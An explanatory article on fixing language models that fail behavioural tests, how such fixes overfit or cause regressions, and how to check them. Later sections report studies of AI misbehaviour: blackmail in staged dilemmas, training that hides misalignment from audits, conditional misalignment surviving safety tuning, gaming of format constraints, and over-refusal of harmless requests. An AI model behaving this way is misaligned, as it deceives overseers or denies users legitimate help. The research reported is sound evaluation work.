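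Wang and Chen then searched a pretraining corpus for text containing these phrases, trained the original models on it, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Attempts containing "the inverse of A" had never succeeded, and now half of them did. The success rate after "Let's recheck" rose only from 5.6% to 6.3%. This suggests that training on text can teach a model a missing operation more easily than the judgement to recover from a mistake.

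The comparison is rough because "the inverse of A" appeared in 56 attempts before the repair and 2,219 after it, probably on different questions. Across the nine main comparisons, final accuracy was only 0.4 to 2.6 points higher with the extra text than without it.

### A training signal for each test type

Training reduces a loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from what the developer wants. Luz de Araujo and Roth defined a loss for each test type. As before, *ŷ₀* is the prediction for the original input, *ŷᵢ* is the prediction for a changed version, and *c\** is the label the model originally ranked highest.

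- MFT: loss = −log *ŷ₀*[*y*], where *y* is the correct label
- INV: loss = −Σ_k *ŷ₀*[*k*] log *ŷᵢ*[*k*], summed over all labels *k*
- DIR: loss = −log(1 − *ε*), where *ε* is the size of the violation

If a change should not make the model more confident, *ε* = max(0, *ŷᵢ*[*c\**] − *ŷ₀*[*c\**]). The table gives invented predictions for a model with two labels and uses natural logarithms.

| Test | Prediction | Loss |
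|---|---|---|
| MFT: "The movie was not good" is negative | Negative 0.20 | 1.61 |
| | Negative 0.90 | 0.11 |
| INV: a new name should change nothing | Positive 0.90, then 0.60 | 0.55 |
| | Positive 0.90, then 0.90 | 0.33 |
| DIR: "I used to think" should not raise confidence | Positive 0.70, then 0.80 | 0.11 |
| | Positive 0.70, then 0.60 | 0 |

The MFT loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. The DIR loss penalises only violations, so any fall in confidence adds nothing to the loss. If a DIR has a known label, as when a tester changes the country in one of two duplicate questions, the developer can use the MFT loss instead.

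The INV loss doesn't use the correct label. For a given original prediction, it is lowest when the changed input gets the same probabilities, but in the table that minimum is still 0.33. If both probabilities rose to 0.99, the loss would be only 0.06, and a model that gave every input the same answer with complete confidence would have a loss of zero. Training that can adjust both predictions may therefore make the model more confident, whether or not it is right.

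This may be why the BERT model labelled nearly all film reviews negative after further training on INV and DIR cases alone. On the suite's MFTs, however, it labelled only 0.3% of cases negative, when 43% were negative. The DIRs gave it little to learn from, because its confidence was already so high that a rise forbidden by the test could usually be penalised by only about 0.03.

In reading comprehension, the model gives the position of the answer in the text, and a harmless change to the text can shift that position. If the tester replaces "Chicago" with "Los Angeles" in "Paul travelled from Chicago to New York", the answer "New York" moves one word to the right. Luz de Araujo and Roth therefore compared predictions only for the words that both versions shared.

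Fine-tuning a model only on labelled tests can damage its other abilities. When the researchers fine-tuned a SQuAD model on the test suite alone, it did almost perfectly on the MFTs, but its share of exactly correct answers to ordinary SQuAD questions fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. When they mixed SQuAD examples into the same training, the share was 83.4%.

### AdaTest's Debugging Loop

Ribeiro and Lundberg also mix in original data. Their Debugging Loop uses the Testing Loop, in which a person picks valid tests from a language model's suggestions, both to find failures and to check repairs:

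1. A person collects failing tests in a topic with the Testing Loop.
2. The developer fine-tunes the model on equal parts of these tests and the original training data.
3. The person runs the Testing Loop on the new model to look for errors that the repair left or caused.
4. The developer adds the new tests and fine-tunes again. The cycle ends when new failures become hard to find.

In the immigration example, the first tests were all sentences that the model should not have labelled negative. The model could pass them all by answering "neutral" whenever a sentence mentioned immigration, which is probably why it then mislabelled "I oppose the Muslim ban". The next round corrected this by adding negative sentences, such as "I am against all deportations", for which "neutral" is the wrong answer.

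A careful developer might have included negative sentences from the start, but other side effects are harder to predict. Tests from one topic trained a model to treat "How do I become more patient?" and "How do I become less irritable?" as duplicates. After this first repair, the model also treated pairs with "more British" and "less American" as duplicates. The next round of testing exposed this error, and further training fixed it.

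### What the adaptive tests added

Ribeiro and Lundberg compared this loop with training on CheckList's templates. They used RoBERTa-Large models for detecting duplicate questions and classifying sentiment, and chose six topics with high failure rates for each task. For template training, they took 50 cases from each topic. For AdaTest, they started with five examples per topic. About three rounds on duplicate questions produced an average of 41.6 tests per topic, and about four rounds on sentiment produced an average of 55.8.

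They then counted how many topics in the CheckList suites each repair fixed or broke. A topic was fixed if its failure rate fell below 20% and broken if it rose above 20%, provided the change was statistically significant. In the great majority of cases, AdaTest data fixed the topics used for training and some others without breaking any, while template data often broke other topics.

The table gives accuracy in per cent after training on all six topics. PAWS consists of sentence pairs made by scrambling words, so two sentences can share nearly all their words and still differ in meaning. DynaSent is a harder sentiment dataset from a different source.

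| Test data | Before repair | Template data | AdaTest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, validation | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| PAWS | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Sentiment, validation | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| DynaSent | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

The two kinds of repair gave nearly the same validation accuracy, but their accuracy on PAWS differed by 21 points. The AdaTest repair scored higher, at 53.8%, but that is poor for a task with two possible answers, so the repaired model still had many faults.

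Using up to 500 template cases instead of 50 gave similar results, as expected if most of the extra cases repeated the same few patterns. AdaTest's sentences were more varied, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. Models trained only on tests from AdaTest's first round also tended to do worse on other topics, which suggests that the later rounds mattered. But a person had searched for new errors over several rounds to produce AdaTest's data, and the experiment didn't test what the same effort could have achieved with better templates.

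Which examples the model was trained on mattered more than how many there were. Ribeiro and Lundberg also trained the duplicate-question model on thousands of labelled examples from Polyjuice, a program that makes altered versions of existing sentences. Training on those examples fixed two topics and broke one, while training on about 250 AdaTest tests fixed eleven and broke none.

The team building a model to detect tasks in emails and meeting notes got a similar result after one member spent about three hours on the Debugging Loop. Teaching the model to recognise tasks written in the passive voice ("the experiment will be run next week") at first made it mistake facts for tasks ("the event will be attended by the dean"). The next round fixed this.

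The team then labelled two new datasets from sources it had not used for training. On the first, the model's F1 score was 51.4 without extra data, 65.6 with data the team had earlier generated using GPT-3, and 77.3 with AdaTest data. The scores on the second were 54.4, 66.0 and 76.5. After seeing how repairs went wrong, the team concluded that the GPT-3 data had almost certainly taught the model shortcuts too.

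### Searching the old training data for damage

A person has to look for new errors in each round of the Debugging Loop. Malon, Li and Kruus (2022), in *Fast Few-shot Debugging for NLU Test Suites*, automate part of this search:

1. Fine-tune the model on ten failed cases until it gets all ten right.
2. Go through the original training data in random order until the program has found 20 examples that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.
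3. Return to the old model and fine-tune it on the ten failed cases and the 20 damaged examples together.

The table shows the results for a BERT model on one suite of inference problems. The middle columns give accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Other cases in the suite | Original test data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.0 | 83.8 | |
| Ten failed cases only | 100.0 | 81.3 | 11 seconds |
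| Ten failed cases and 20 damaged examples | 100.0 | 84.1 | 25 seconds |
| Full retraining with the ten cases mixed in | 46.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 hours |

Full retraining did worse on the suite, probably because ten cases have little influence among hundreds of thousands. Malon and colleagues compared five fast methods, and theirs kept the highest accuracy on the original data in 11 of 13 suites. Its worst result was on a sentiment suite about whose opinion counts, where accuracy on the tests rose from 61.6% to 77.7% but accuracy on the original data fell from 92.5% to 88.5%.

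The perfect score on the suite is less impressive than it looks, because the other cases came from the same templates as the ten used for training. The researchers acknowledge that templates make a fault easier to learn and call for suites without them. The search can also detect damage only if it shows up in the original training data. If a sentiment dataset contained nothing about immigration, the search would not reveal that the model now misread "I oppose the Muslim ban".

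### Estimating the damage beforehand

He, Ribeiro and Khani (2023), in *Targeted Data Generation*, estimate a repair's benefit and harm before anybody writes new examples. A program divides validation data into groups of similar examples. For a group *c* on which the model *M* does badly, the program trains *M* further on some of the group's examples, mixed with original data, to produce *M′*. It then calculates two scores:

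generalisation(*c*) = Acc(*M′*, *c*_val) − Acc(*M*, *c*_val)

interference(*c*) = Acc(*M*, *D*_val) − Acc(*M′*, *D*_val)

Here *c*_val contains examples of the group that *M′* has not trained on, and *D*_val is the whole validation set. If extra training raises accuracy on one group from 60% to 68% and lowers overall accuracy from 93.0% to 92.9%, the group's generalisation is 8 points and its interference is 0.1 points. A second group that gained 15 points while overall accuracy fell by 5 points would be a worse candidate for repair.

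He and colleagues compared several ways of forming groups. When all the sentiment examples in a group had the same label, the average generalisation was 13.2 points, but interference was 19.3. The model had probably just learned to give that label more often. Groups based on the model's internal representations, without regard to labels, produced smaller gains but almost no interference, so the researchers used those.

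For the Quora questions, every grouping caused high interference. The researchers read some examples and found inconsistent labels. "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" were labelled as duplicates, but "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?" were labelled as different. Adding more examples would not have helped, so the researchers recommended cleaning the data.

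Twelve people each spent up to 90 minutes labelling sentences from GPT-3 for the groups chosen for repair. Training on everyone's examples raised average accuracy from 81.5% to 83.0% on two sentiment groups and from 60.6% to 64.9% on ten inference groups. Overall accuracy rose by 0.55 points for sentiment (two or three of about 436 sentences) and 0.16 points for inference (eight of 4,908 pairs). Training on automatic paraphrases of the same inference groups lowered overall accuracy from 93.5% to 86.5%, so choosing a group well does not ensure that training on it will help.

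*CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the search for weak groups to models that write long answers. It starts from rubrics for finance and law, with criteria such as "the response cites the controlling statute", and treats each criterion as a small behavioural test. A program groups similar criteria from different questions and finds the groups that the target model fails most often. A generator then writes new questions that require the abilities those groups test, and a stronger model answers them. The target model trains on about 1,000 of these examples.

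The researchers compared this with two other ways of choosing the same amount of training data: grouping whole questions, as EvalTree does, and picking questions at random. Across four small open models and two subjects, CRAFT had the best average in seven of eight comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, averaged 42.5% on finance, against 36.0% for EvalTree and 36.6% for random questions. Some individual results were worse with CRAFT. On questions about company filings, Qwen3-8B scored 12.7% with CRAFT and 21.8% with random questions. The comparison covers only retrained models, so it doesn't show how much they improved on the originals.

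*Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes an agent that runs the whole repair for small models already in use. The agent first checks that a weakness is systematic rather than random, and it reuses the failures it generates for this check as training examples. It also checks whether more data could plausibly help. Unlike AdaTest, which continues training the latest version, the agent always retrains the base model on the revised dataset. A developer can therefore easily undo a bad repair by going back to the previous dataset.

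### Repairs written as rules

Every repair so far changes weights that the model also uses for other inputs. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, instead let a developer write a rule such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". They add two components to a classifier. The gate estimates the probability that the rule's condition *c* applies to an input *x*, and the interpreter makes a new prediction using the consequence *q*. The final prediction combines the interpreter's output with the original model's:

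Fix(*x*) = *g*(*x*, *c*) · *I*(*x*, *q*) + [1 − *g*(*x*, *c*)] · *f*(*x*)

In an invented example, the original model *f* gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 0.30 probability of being positive. If the gate *g* returns 0.95 and the interpreter *I* returns 0.90, the combined probability is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30, or 0.87. For "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant", the gate might return 0.02, which leaves the original prediction almost unchanged.

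The two components need training once, before the developer writes any rules. Murty and colleagues trained them on artificial examples containing made-up words like "wug", whose meaning changed from one example to the next. Because the interpreter could not memorise these meanings, it had to learn to get them from the rule.

On restaurant reviews containing slang, a few rules raised accuracy from 89.1% to 93.2%. The model still got all 67 control sentences, which used words like "bomb" literally, right. Fine-tuning on 16 labelled reviews matched the rules' accuracy on slang, but accuracy on the control sentences fell as training data grew, apparently because the model learned that "bomb" is always positive. On two other datasets, fine-tuning needed over 100 labelled examples to match the rules.

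The method has limits. The gate checks every rule for every input, so predictions slow down as the list grows. It can apply only the best-matching rule to each input. Rules can also depend on one another. In a task of deciding whether two people were married, six of seven rules lowered the F1 score when used alone, but all seven together raised it from 65.5 to 72.9. With only one rule, the gate often applied it where it did not belong, and it tended to choose a better rule once the others were available. A developer who deletes one rule therefore has to test the rest again.

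### A used test no longer measures the model

When a model passes a test it was trained on, it may have acquired the ability or only learned that test, so the test is no longer good evidence of the ability. Ribeiro and Lundberg accept losing tests in this way because AdaTest's users can produce new ones quickly. The loss is more serious for a suite like CheckList's, which took people much longer to write.

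The problem also affects tests that only resemble the training examples. In 2026, Anthropic reported training a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its evaluations of misaligned behaviour. The model improved on that evaluation but not on separate automated audits, so the training had made misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

A team can avoid this by splitting its suite before training, but it must choose the split carefully. In the earlier invented example, a model failed all fifty sentences containing "can't say I". If the team trains on 25 of them at random and tests on the other 25, the two halves will differ only in their verbs and nouns, so the model will probably pass. The team would learn more by training on "can't say I" and testing on forms such as "I'd hardly say I" and "nobody could claim I". Luz de Araujo and Roth found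 that models did better on new cases of the behaviours they had trained on than on behaviours left out of training. In 2023, they advised against training on behavioural tests with the methods then available.

Tests also lose some of their value when a team uses them to choose between repairs. If the team tries ten repairs and keeps the one that scores best on the suite, part of its score will be luck. He et al. therefore chose their groups using half of the validation data and kept the other half for the final measurement. Gupta et al. diagnosed weaknesses with CRAFT on one dataset and tested the repaired models on 13 others, none of which required long written answers like those in the diagnosis.

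If the team has trained on every test, it needs new ones, preferably from someone who has not seen the old ones. A generator prompted with the old tests is likely to produce close variations on them. The team should also record which tests, templates and prompts went into each round of training, so that nobody later mistakes them for new ones.

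## Checking whether a fix generalises or causes new errors

Leaving the failed tests out of training wastes what the team found, but if the model is trained on them, a better pass rate may only mean that it has learned those tests.

Withholding whole functionalities is a stricter check than splitting the cases at random. The team trains on every functionality except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each functionality. The average result estimates how a model trained on the suite would handle behaviours the suite doesn't cover. For example, CheckList's sentiment suite tests whether changing a person's name alters the prediction, but not whether changing an organisation's name does.

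The team can also withhold a whole capability or test type. If it withholds only "a negated positive statement is negative", the model still trains on other kinds of negation, but if it withholds the whole negation capability, the model trains on none. Withholding all MFTs leaves only INVs and DIRs to train on, many of which have no labels.

### Training on HateCheck

Luz de Araujo and Roth tried this in 2022 with HateCheck, which has 3,728 test sentences. They fine-tuned BERT on tweets that people had labelled as hateful or not, then trained it further on part of HateCheck. Each time, they withheld one of the 29 functionalities, one of the 11 functionality classes, or one of the seven targeted groups.

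The extra training significantly improved accuracy on withheld functionalities and withheld groups. Accuracy on withheld classes fell slightly, possibly by chance. The training therefore seemed to help only with behaviours related to those it covered. Withheld groups were the easiest, probably because a model that has learned a hateful pattern from six groups only has to recognise it with a seventh group's name.

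After training on HateCheck cases, the model's F1 score on ordinary tweets fell. One harmless tweet asked for a scholarship, with a space between every letter. The model's probability for the correct label, "not hateful", dropped from 98.5% to 1.4%. HateCheck uses spaced-out letters only in hateful sentences, because it tests whether people can disguise hate that way. This is harmless in a test, but training on these sentences taught the model to treat the spacing itself as a sign of hate.

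### Three tasks, four ways of training

In 2023, Luz de Araujo and Roth extended the experiment to CheckList's suites for sentiment analysis, duplicate-question detection and reading comprehension, and called their method BELUGA. They compared four ways of training BERT models:

1. on the original data only
2. on the original data, then on the tests
3. on the original data and the tests together
4. on the original data, then on the original data and the tests together

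They combined each of the last three with eight training methods, which made 24 combinations per task. One method was ordinary fine-tuning, and the other seven were meant to help a model generalise:

- **L2** adds a stronger penalty on large weights.
- **Dropout** switches off random parts of the network during training, here at three times the usual rate.
- **Linear probing** trains only the final layer.
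- **Linear probing, then fine-tuning** trains the final layer first and the whole model afterwards.
- **Invariant risk minimisation** treats each functionality as a separate group and looks for patterns that hold in all of them.
- **Group-DRO** concentrates on the group with the highest loss.
- **Fish** favours changes to the weights that help several groups at once.

Each model got a score that combined its average pass rate on the tests, *s*_tests, with its result on the original test data, *s*_original:

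*G* = 2 × *s*_tests × *s*_original / (*s*_tests + *s*_original)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low. In reading comprehension, the original model's *G* of 67.58 implies that it passed about 56% of the tests. Training on the tests alone raised the pass rate to nearly 90% but cut the share of exact answers on SQuAD from 84.58% to 3.82%. The harmonic mean of 90 and 3.82 is 7.33, whereas an ordinary average would be about 47, which could make the model look mediocre.

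Five of the eight methods collapsed like this when the second round of training contained only tests, but Fish did not. Its model still answered 84.03% of SQuAD questions exactly, and its *G* of 90.61 implies that it passed about 98% of new cases of the behaviours it had trained on. But on withheld capabilities its *G* was 66.00, no better than the original model's 67.58. A team that checked only the first two results would have accepted the repair without seeing this.

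### How far the training carried over

The table gives *G* for the original model and the average *G* of the 24 combinations on behaviours withheld from training. The last column shows by how much the best combination beat the original model on withheld capabilities.

| Task | Original model | Withheld functionalities | Withheld capabilities | Withheld test types | Best gain on withheld capabilities |
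|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.94 | 85.97 | 78.15 | 69.54 | 12.84 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.70 | 75.04 | 72.22 | 71.55 | 2.19 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.58 | 49.23 | 46.66 | 43.46 | 0.51 |

In every row, the average falls as the withheld tests become less like the ones used for training. The reading averages are especially low because they include the collapsed models, but even the best reading result on withheld capabilities was not significantly better than the original model's. For duplicate questions, seven of the 24 combinations produced a significant gain on withheld capabilities, compared with 20 for sentiment.

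The labels may partly explain why sentiment analysis gained the most. SST-2 has no neutral sentences, whereas the test suite has many, across several capabilities. A model that learned to answer "neutral" from the vocabulary tests could also use that answer in the fairness tests. That is useful, but it doesn't show that training on vocabulary tests improves how a model handles fairness.

### Passing by giving the same answer

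Withholding the MFTs from training produced the sentiment model that labelled 95% of film reviews negative but almost none of the suite's MFTs. The model could treat film reviews and the suite's sentences differently and still pass most INVs and DIRs, because each of those tests compares its outputs on two versions of a sentence from the same source.

The duplicate-question model avoided this when it was trained without MFTs, probably because the DIRs for that task have known labels. It classified 58.7% of the Quora pairs as non-duplicates, close to the true share of 63.3%.

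Labelled tests were not enough to prevent the problem in reading comprehension. Some models handled the MFTs almost perfectly but answered INVs and ordinary questions with the first word, a full stop or nothing. CheckList's reading MFTs come from templates, while its INVs are altered SQuAD questions. The models had apparently learned to tell template text from real text and to attempt a proper answer only for template text.

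### One sentence form, two correct answers

"Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" are duplicates, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" are not. The templates for the two functionalities are nearly identical, and only the relation between the people determines whether the questions are duplicates.

A model trained on the first functionality but not the second can learn that swapping the names never matters, and it will then get nearly all the "lying to" pairs wrong. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that models sometimes did better on such tests when the whole capability was left out of training, because they had no chance to learn the misleading rule.

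A team that repairs one side of such a contrast should therefore also train on the other side, then test both with relations that appear in neither training set, such as "married to" and "afraid of". Testing the opposite side is a better check than running a random sample of other tests, because it targets the shortcut the model is most likely to learn from the new examples.

### What protected the original abilities

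Keeping the original data in the second round of training made the biggest difference. Averaged over methods and tasks, the models scored 67.52 on the original test data when that round contained only behavioural tests, and 87.98 when it contained both the tests and the original data. The original models averaged 89.2. Mixing the two kinds of data from the start gave 76.33, mainly because some of the special methods treated the original data as one group among as many as 54 and trained on too little of it.

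With ordinary fine-tuning, mixing from the start worked nearly as well as the two-step version. None of the seven special methods was consistently the best. When Luz de Araujo and Roth averaged all the *G* scores, the two-step version with ordinary fine-tuning reached 78.77, and more dropout raised this only to 79.17.

Even this version usually reduced accuracy on the original data. The average loss was 1.43 points for sentiment (about six of the 436 test sentences), 0.50 for duplicate questions and 1.73 for reading. The gains on withheld capabilities were also unreliable, which supports the two researchers' advice against training on behavioural tests with the techniques of 2023. That advice is based on BERT models and on suites written for testing, where most sentences come from a limited number of templates.

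### CoDev: searching where two models disagree

The number of checks grows as different people repair different behaviours of the same model. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (Khani and Ribeiro, 2023) presents CoDev, a method for finding where a repair is incomplete or conflicts with something else. In CoDev, a "concept" is a behaviour that a user wants to teach the model, such as "mentioning a religion does not make a sentence positive or negative".

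CoDev trains a small local model for each concept. It also trains one global model on the original data and all the concepts together. To teach a new concept, the user and the program repeat these steps:

1. The program trains the local model on the user's labelled examples, of which there may be only a few at first.
2. GPT-3 writes more examples, prompted mostly with those on which the local and global models disagree.
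3. The user labels new sentences on which the two models disagree, and rejects any that don't belong to the concept.
4. The program updates both models. The loop ends when it can find no more disagreements.

Each disagreement between the global and local models is useful because at least one of them must be wrong. In a small trial, the global model, which was the one being repaired, wrongly labelled "Alice practices Islam daily" as negative. The local model labelled "Alice is a radical Islamist" as neutral, which the user considered wrong. This meant the user's examples had not yet defined the concept well enough.

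Khani and Ribeiro use a small calculation to show why such disagreements arise. Suppose a model predicts *w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + *w₃x₃*, and training picks whichever weights fit the data with the smallest sum of squares. The concept has one example, the input (1, 1, 0) with the answer 2, so the local model's weights are (1, 1, 0). The original data also have one example, (0, 1, 1) with the answer 2. The global model must fit both examples, so its weights are (2/3, 4/3, 2/3).

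Both examples are correct, but the global model now gives the third feature some weight when it should have none within the concept. For the input (0, 0, 1), the local model predicts 0 and the global model 2/3. If the user confirms that the answer is 0, the global weights become (0, 2, 0), which fit all three examples.

Whenever somebody adds a concept, CoDev compares the new global model with the local models of all earlier concepts. It requests labels from those concepts' users only if new disagreements appear. Software teams similarly rerun regression tests after every change to check that old features still work.

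### Failures left after AdaTest had finished

Ribeiro and Lundberg used AdaTest to repair six duplicate-question concepts, continuing until new failures became hard to find. Khani and Ribeiro then applied CoDev to the same concepts and soon found about five more kinds of failure in each.

Some of the repaired model's failures came from shortcuts. It treated "How can I become a mysterious person?" and "How can I become someone with no mystery?" as duplicates, perhaps because it had trained on pairs in which a negation and an antonym cancel out. In other failures, the model had learned a concept too narrowly. It had learned that an added adjective can change a question, but it still treated a question about a "famous court case" and one about a "famous American court case" as duplicates. A tester's impression that failures have become hard to find is therefore a poor reason to stop testing,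 because it may only mean that the current search is no longer producing new kinds of test.

The researchers then tested for interference between pairs of concepts that seemed likely to conflict. For each method, they trained one model on the first concept and another on both. They labelled 50 sentences from the first concept on which the two models disagreed, and counted how often adding the second concept had corrected an answer or introduced an error.

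| Concepts | Method | Broken | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms, then added modifiers | CoDev | 7 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| | AdaTest | 24 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Synonyms, then "less X" as "more" of its antonym | CoDev | 9 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| | AdaTest | 18 of 50 | 18 of 50 |

The remaining sentences were invalid, off topic or had no clear label. AdaTest's data did much more damage in the first pair. But these numbers are not failure rates, because every sentence came from places where the models disagreed, and the table doesn't show how common those places were. CoDev started with AdaTest's examples and added more, so some of its advantage may come from the extra labelled data.

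A more controlled experiment used Amazon reviews that mentioned "battery life" or "my skin". The researchers started with ten reviews in which every mention of battery life was positive and every mention of skin was negative. Over five rounds they added 50 examples, chosen by CoDev or drawn at random from reviews with the same bias. A large, accurate classifier supplied the labels in place of a person.

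| Training | Accuracy on biased reviews | Accuracy on all such reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.7% | 82.6% |
| Random biased examples | 98.6% | 80.7% |
| CoDev | 94.9% | 94.5% |

With random examples, the model improved on reviews that fitted the bias and got slightly worse overall. CoDev avoided this because its local model had learned that battery life is always good, while the global model had not. The two models gave different predictions for complaints, such as one about a battery that died early, so GPT-3 then wrote sentences of that kind.

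Like SynthEval, CoDev can miss errors that both models make. To catch some of these, it samples some sentences on which the models agree, mostly in the early rounds, and relies on other concepts to expose shortcuts that one pair of models shares. It also can't settle disagreements between users about how to label a sentence.

### Whether chat models learn the test

Research since 2025 has found similar problems in chat models, including with simple instructions about format. *IFEval*, a popular benchmark, has 25 types of constraint that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote 58 new types in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. Many models scored above 80% on the old constraints, but leading models such as Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50% on the new ones.

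The researchers attribute the gap to overfitting. But they deliberately chose difficult constraints, such as writing two statements for every question, so the difficulty probably explains some of the gap. Their training experiments are easier to interpret. They rewarded Tülu 3, a model with eight billion weights, for satisfying the old constraints and 29 additional types, none of which appeared in the new benchmark. Its score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on the old benchmark and from 25.5 to 44.6 on the new one, so part of what it learned carried over to the new constraints.

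The general quality of its replies also got worse, with its AlpacaEval score falling from 33.5 to 21.3. One over-trained model responded to a mathematics problem about a flower shop by repeatedly printing the required keywords in bold. When the researchers also rewarded good replies to the main request, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the score on the new constraints was only 30.

In the withholding experiments, leaving constraints on length or keywords out of training lowered the score on the old benchmark most, while leaving out constraints on capital letters hardly affected it. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences also did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on that lower range.

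*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) also describes how training on such constraints can draw a model away from its main task. In the paper's training data, constraints apply to particular sections of a document, and the score includes the main task. Models trained on this data were much less likely to game the constraints.

Anthropic also had to choose between training data that resembled the test and data that differed from it when it tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from acting unethically in staged dilemmas. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, all showing good behaviour, only reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%. Training on replies that explained the ethical reasoning reduced it to 3%, and using more of these replies reduced it to about 1%.

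A dataset of conversations in which users ask for advice about their own dilemmas worked equally well with one twenty-eighth of the text. The resulting model also did better on a broader set of automated audits. Because the training conversations were so unlike the tests, the low rate of misconduct was better evidence that the model's behaviour had changed generally.

Such transfer isn't guaranteed. Anthropic also lowered the rate of blackmail in its tests from 65% to 19% by training on documents and stories about well-behaved AI. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of similar training on a different model did not carry over to more realistic chat and agent tests.

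### Fixes that damage the opposite behaviour

A chat model should keep a correct answer when a user merely objects, and change a wrong answer when a user supplies evidence. The two situations look alike, as the "dating" and "lying to" questions do. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models, with three to eight billion weights each, to resist pressure such as "Are you sure?"

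Llama 3.1 8B became 32.9 points less likely to give in on a set of fact-checking questions, which would have looked like a success if only sycophancy had been tested. But it also became less likely to correct itself when given a passage containing the answer, by 53.7 points if the passage was labelled as a reference note and 48.9 if the user presented it as an opinion.

Training on both behaviours together solved the problem in that case. The model still gave in 26.4 points less often than before, and it corrected itself slightly more often. But in seven of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, joint training failed to improve both behaviours. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drove both behaviours, which may be why the two are hard to separate.

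A model can also make opposite errors with refusals, by answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes how safety training can cause the second error by linking stock refusals to the wording of harmful requests, which some harmless requests share.

### Damage far from the fix

Later training can undo an earlier repair even if the new data are unrelated to it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 cases of fine-tuning on harmless data, such as general instructions, mathematics and medical questions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. A company that fine-tunes a chat model, even on harmless data, should therefore repeat the safety tests.

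The choice of tests matters because a fix can cause errors in one area that broad tests miss. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that training on well-behaved examples sometimes increased misbehaviour in the same area. After training on privacy examples, Llama 3.2 3B misbehaved in 31.2% of privacy tests, while broad alignment benchmarks showed no considerable change.

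A repair can also hide a fault from standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misbehave in other conversations. They then trained it on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, after which it passed the standard tests almost perfectly. But when its instructions resembled those in the insecure-code data, it still occasionally misbehaved on two of the eight test questions. A team should therefore repeat its tests in the setting where the fault began.

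Some side effects are hard to predict. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on outdated bird names made a model behave as if it lived in the 19th century, even on topics other than birds. Automated searches can help find such effects. After researchers edited facts stored in a model, its scores on a standard persona test barely changed. However, the search in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) found that the model had become more likely to endorse harmful actions and tended to drift into political topics.

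Averages can hide damage even on the original data. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, count negative flips, meaning cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong:

negative flip rate = cases the new model broke / cases the old model got right

One study looked at real updates of open models with seven to nine billion weights. On one programming benchmark, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that the old version had solved, or at least 8% of them.

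### Accepting or rejecting a fix

A team should run five checks before accepting a repair. In this invented example, a sentiment model misread "can't say I", so the team fine-tuned it on 50 failed cases mixed with original data.

| Check | Example | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh cases | "Can't say I cared for the dessert" is negative | 96% | 6% |
| Withheld functionalities | "Nobody could call the staff friendly" is negative | 70% | 41% |
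| Nearby opposites | "I can't say I had any complaints" is positive | 8% | 63% |
| Original data | 5,000 ordinary held-out reviews | 8.0% | 8.4% |
| Earlier fixes | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" is positive | 5% | 7% |

The team should reject this repair because the nearby opposites show that the model now treats "can't say" as a sign of criticism. The fresh cases, written by someone who hadn't seen the training examples, do suggest that the repair worked, and the withheld functionality also improved. The team should add praise containing "can't say" to the training data, retrain from the old model, and write new opposites for the next check.

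The result on the original data also needs checking. Suppose that, out of 5,000 reviews, the new model gets 60 wrong that the old model got right, and gets 40 right that the old model got wrong. Accuracy falls by 20 reviews, or 0.4 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is roughly √(60 + 40)/5,000, or 0.2 points, so the true loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.8 points. Reading the 60 new errors may reveal a pattern that the average doesn't show.

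If the team ran 100 cases for the earlier fix, the rise from 5% to 7% means only two more failures, so the team should run more cases before drawing a conclusion. It also has to repeat this check for every earlier fix. If each new repair had a 5% chance of breaking each earlier fix, independently of the others, it would have a 64% chance of breaking at least one of 20 earlier fixes (1 − 0.95²⁰).

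A good average over the five checks shouldn't make up for a bad result on one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built this rule into their scoring when they had AI agents develop repairs for ten faults, including sycophancy and deception. For each of three to five benchmarks, they calculated how much of the possible improvement a repair achieved:

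share achieved = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

They then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected any repair that clearly lowered the model's general abilities. For all ten faults, the top-scoring repair also improved the result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Repairs developed on a single benchmark did not generalise.

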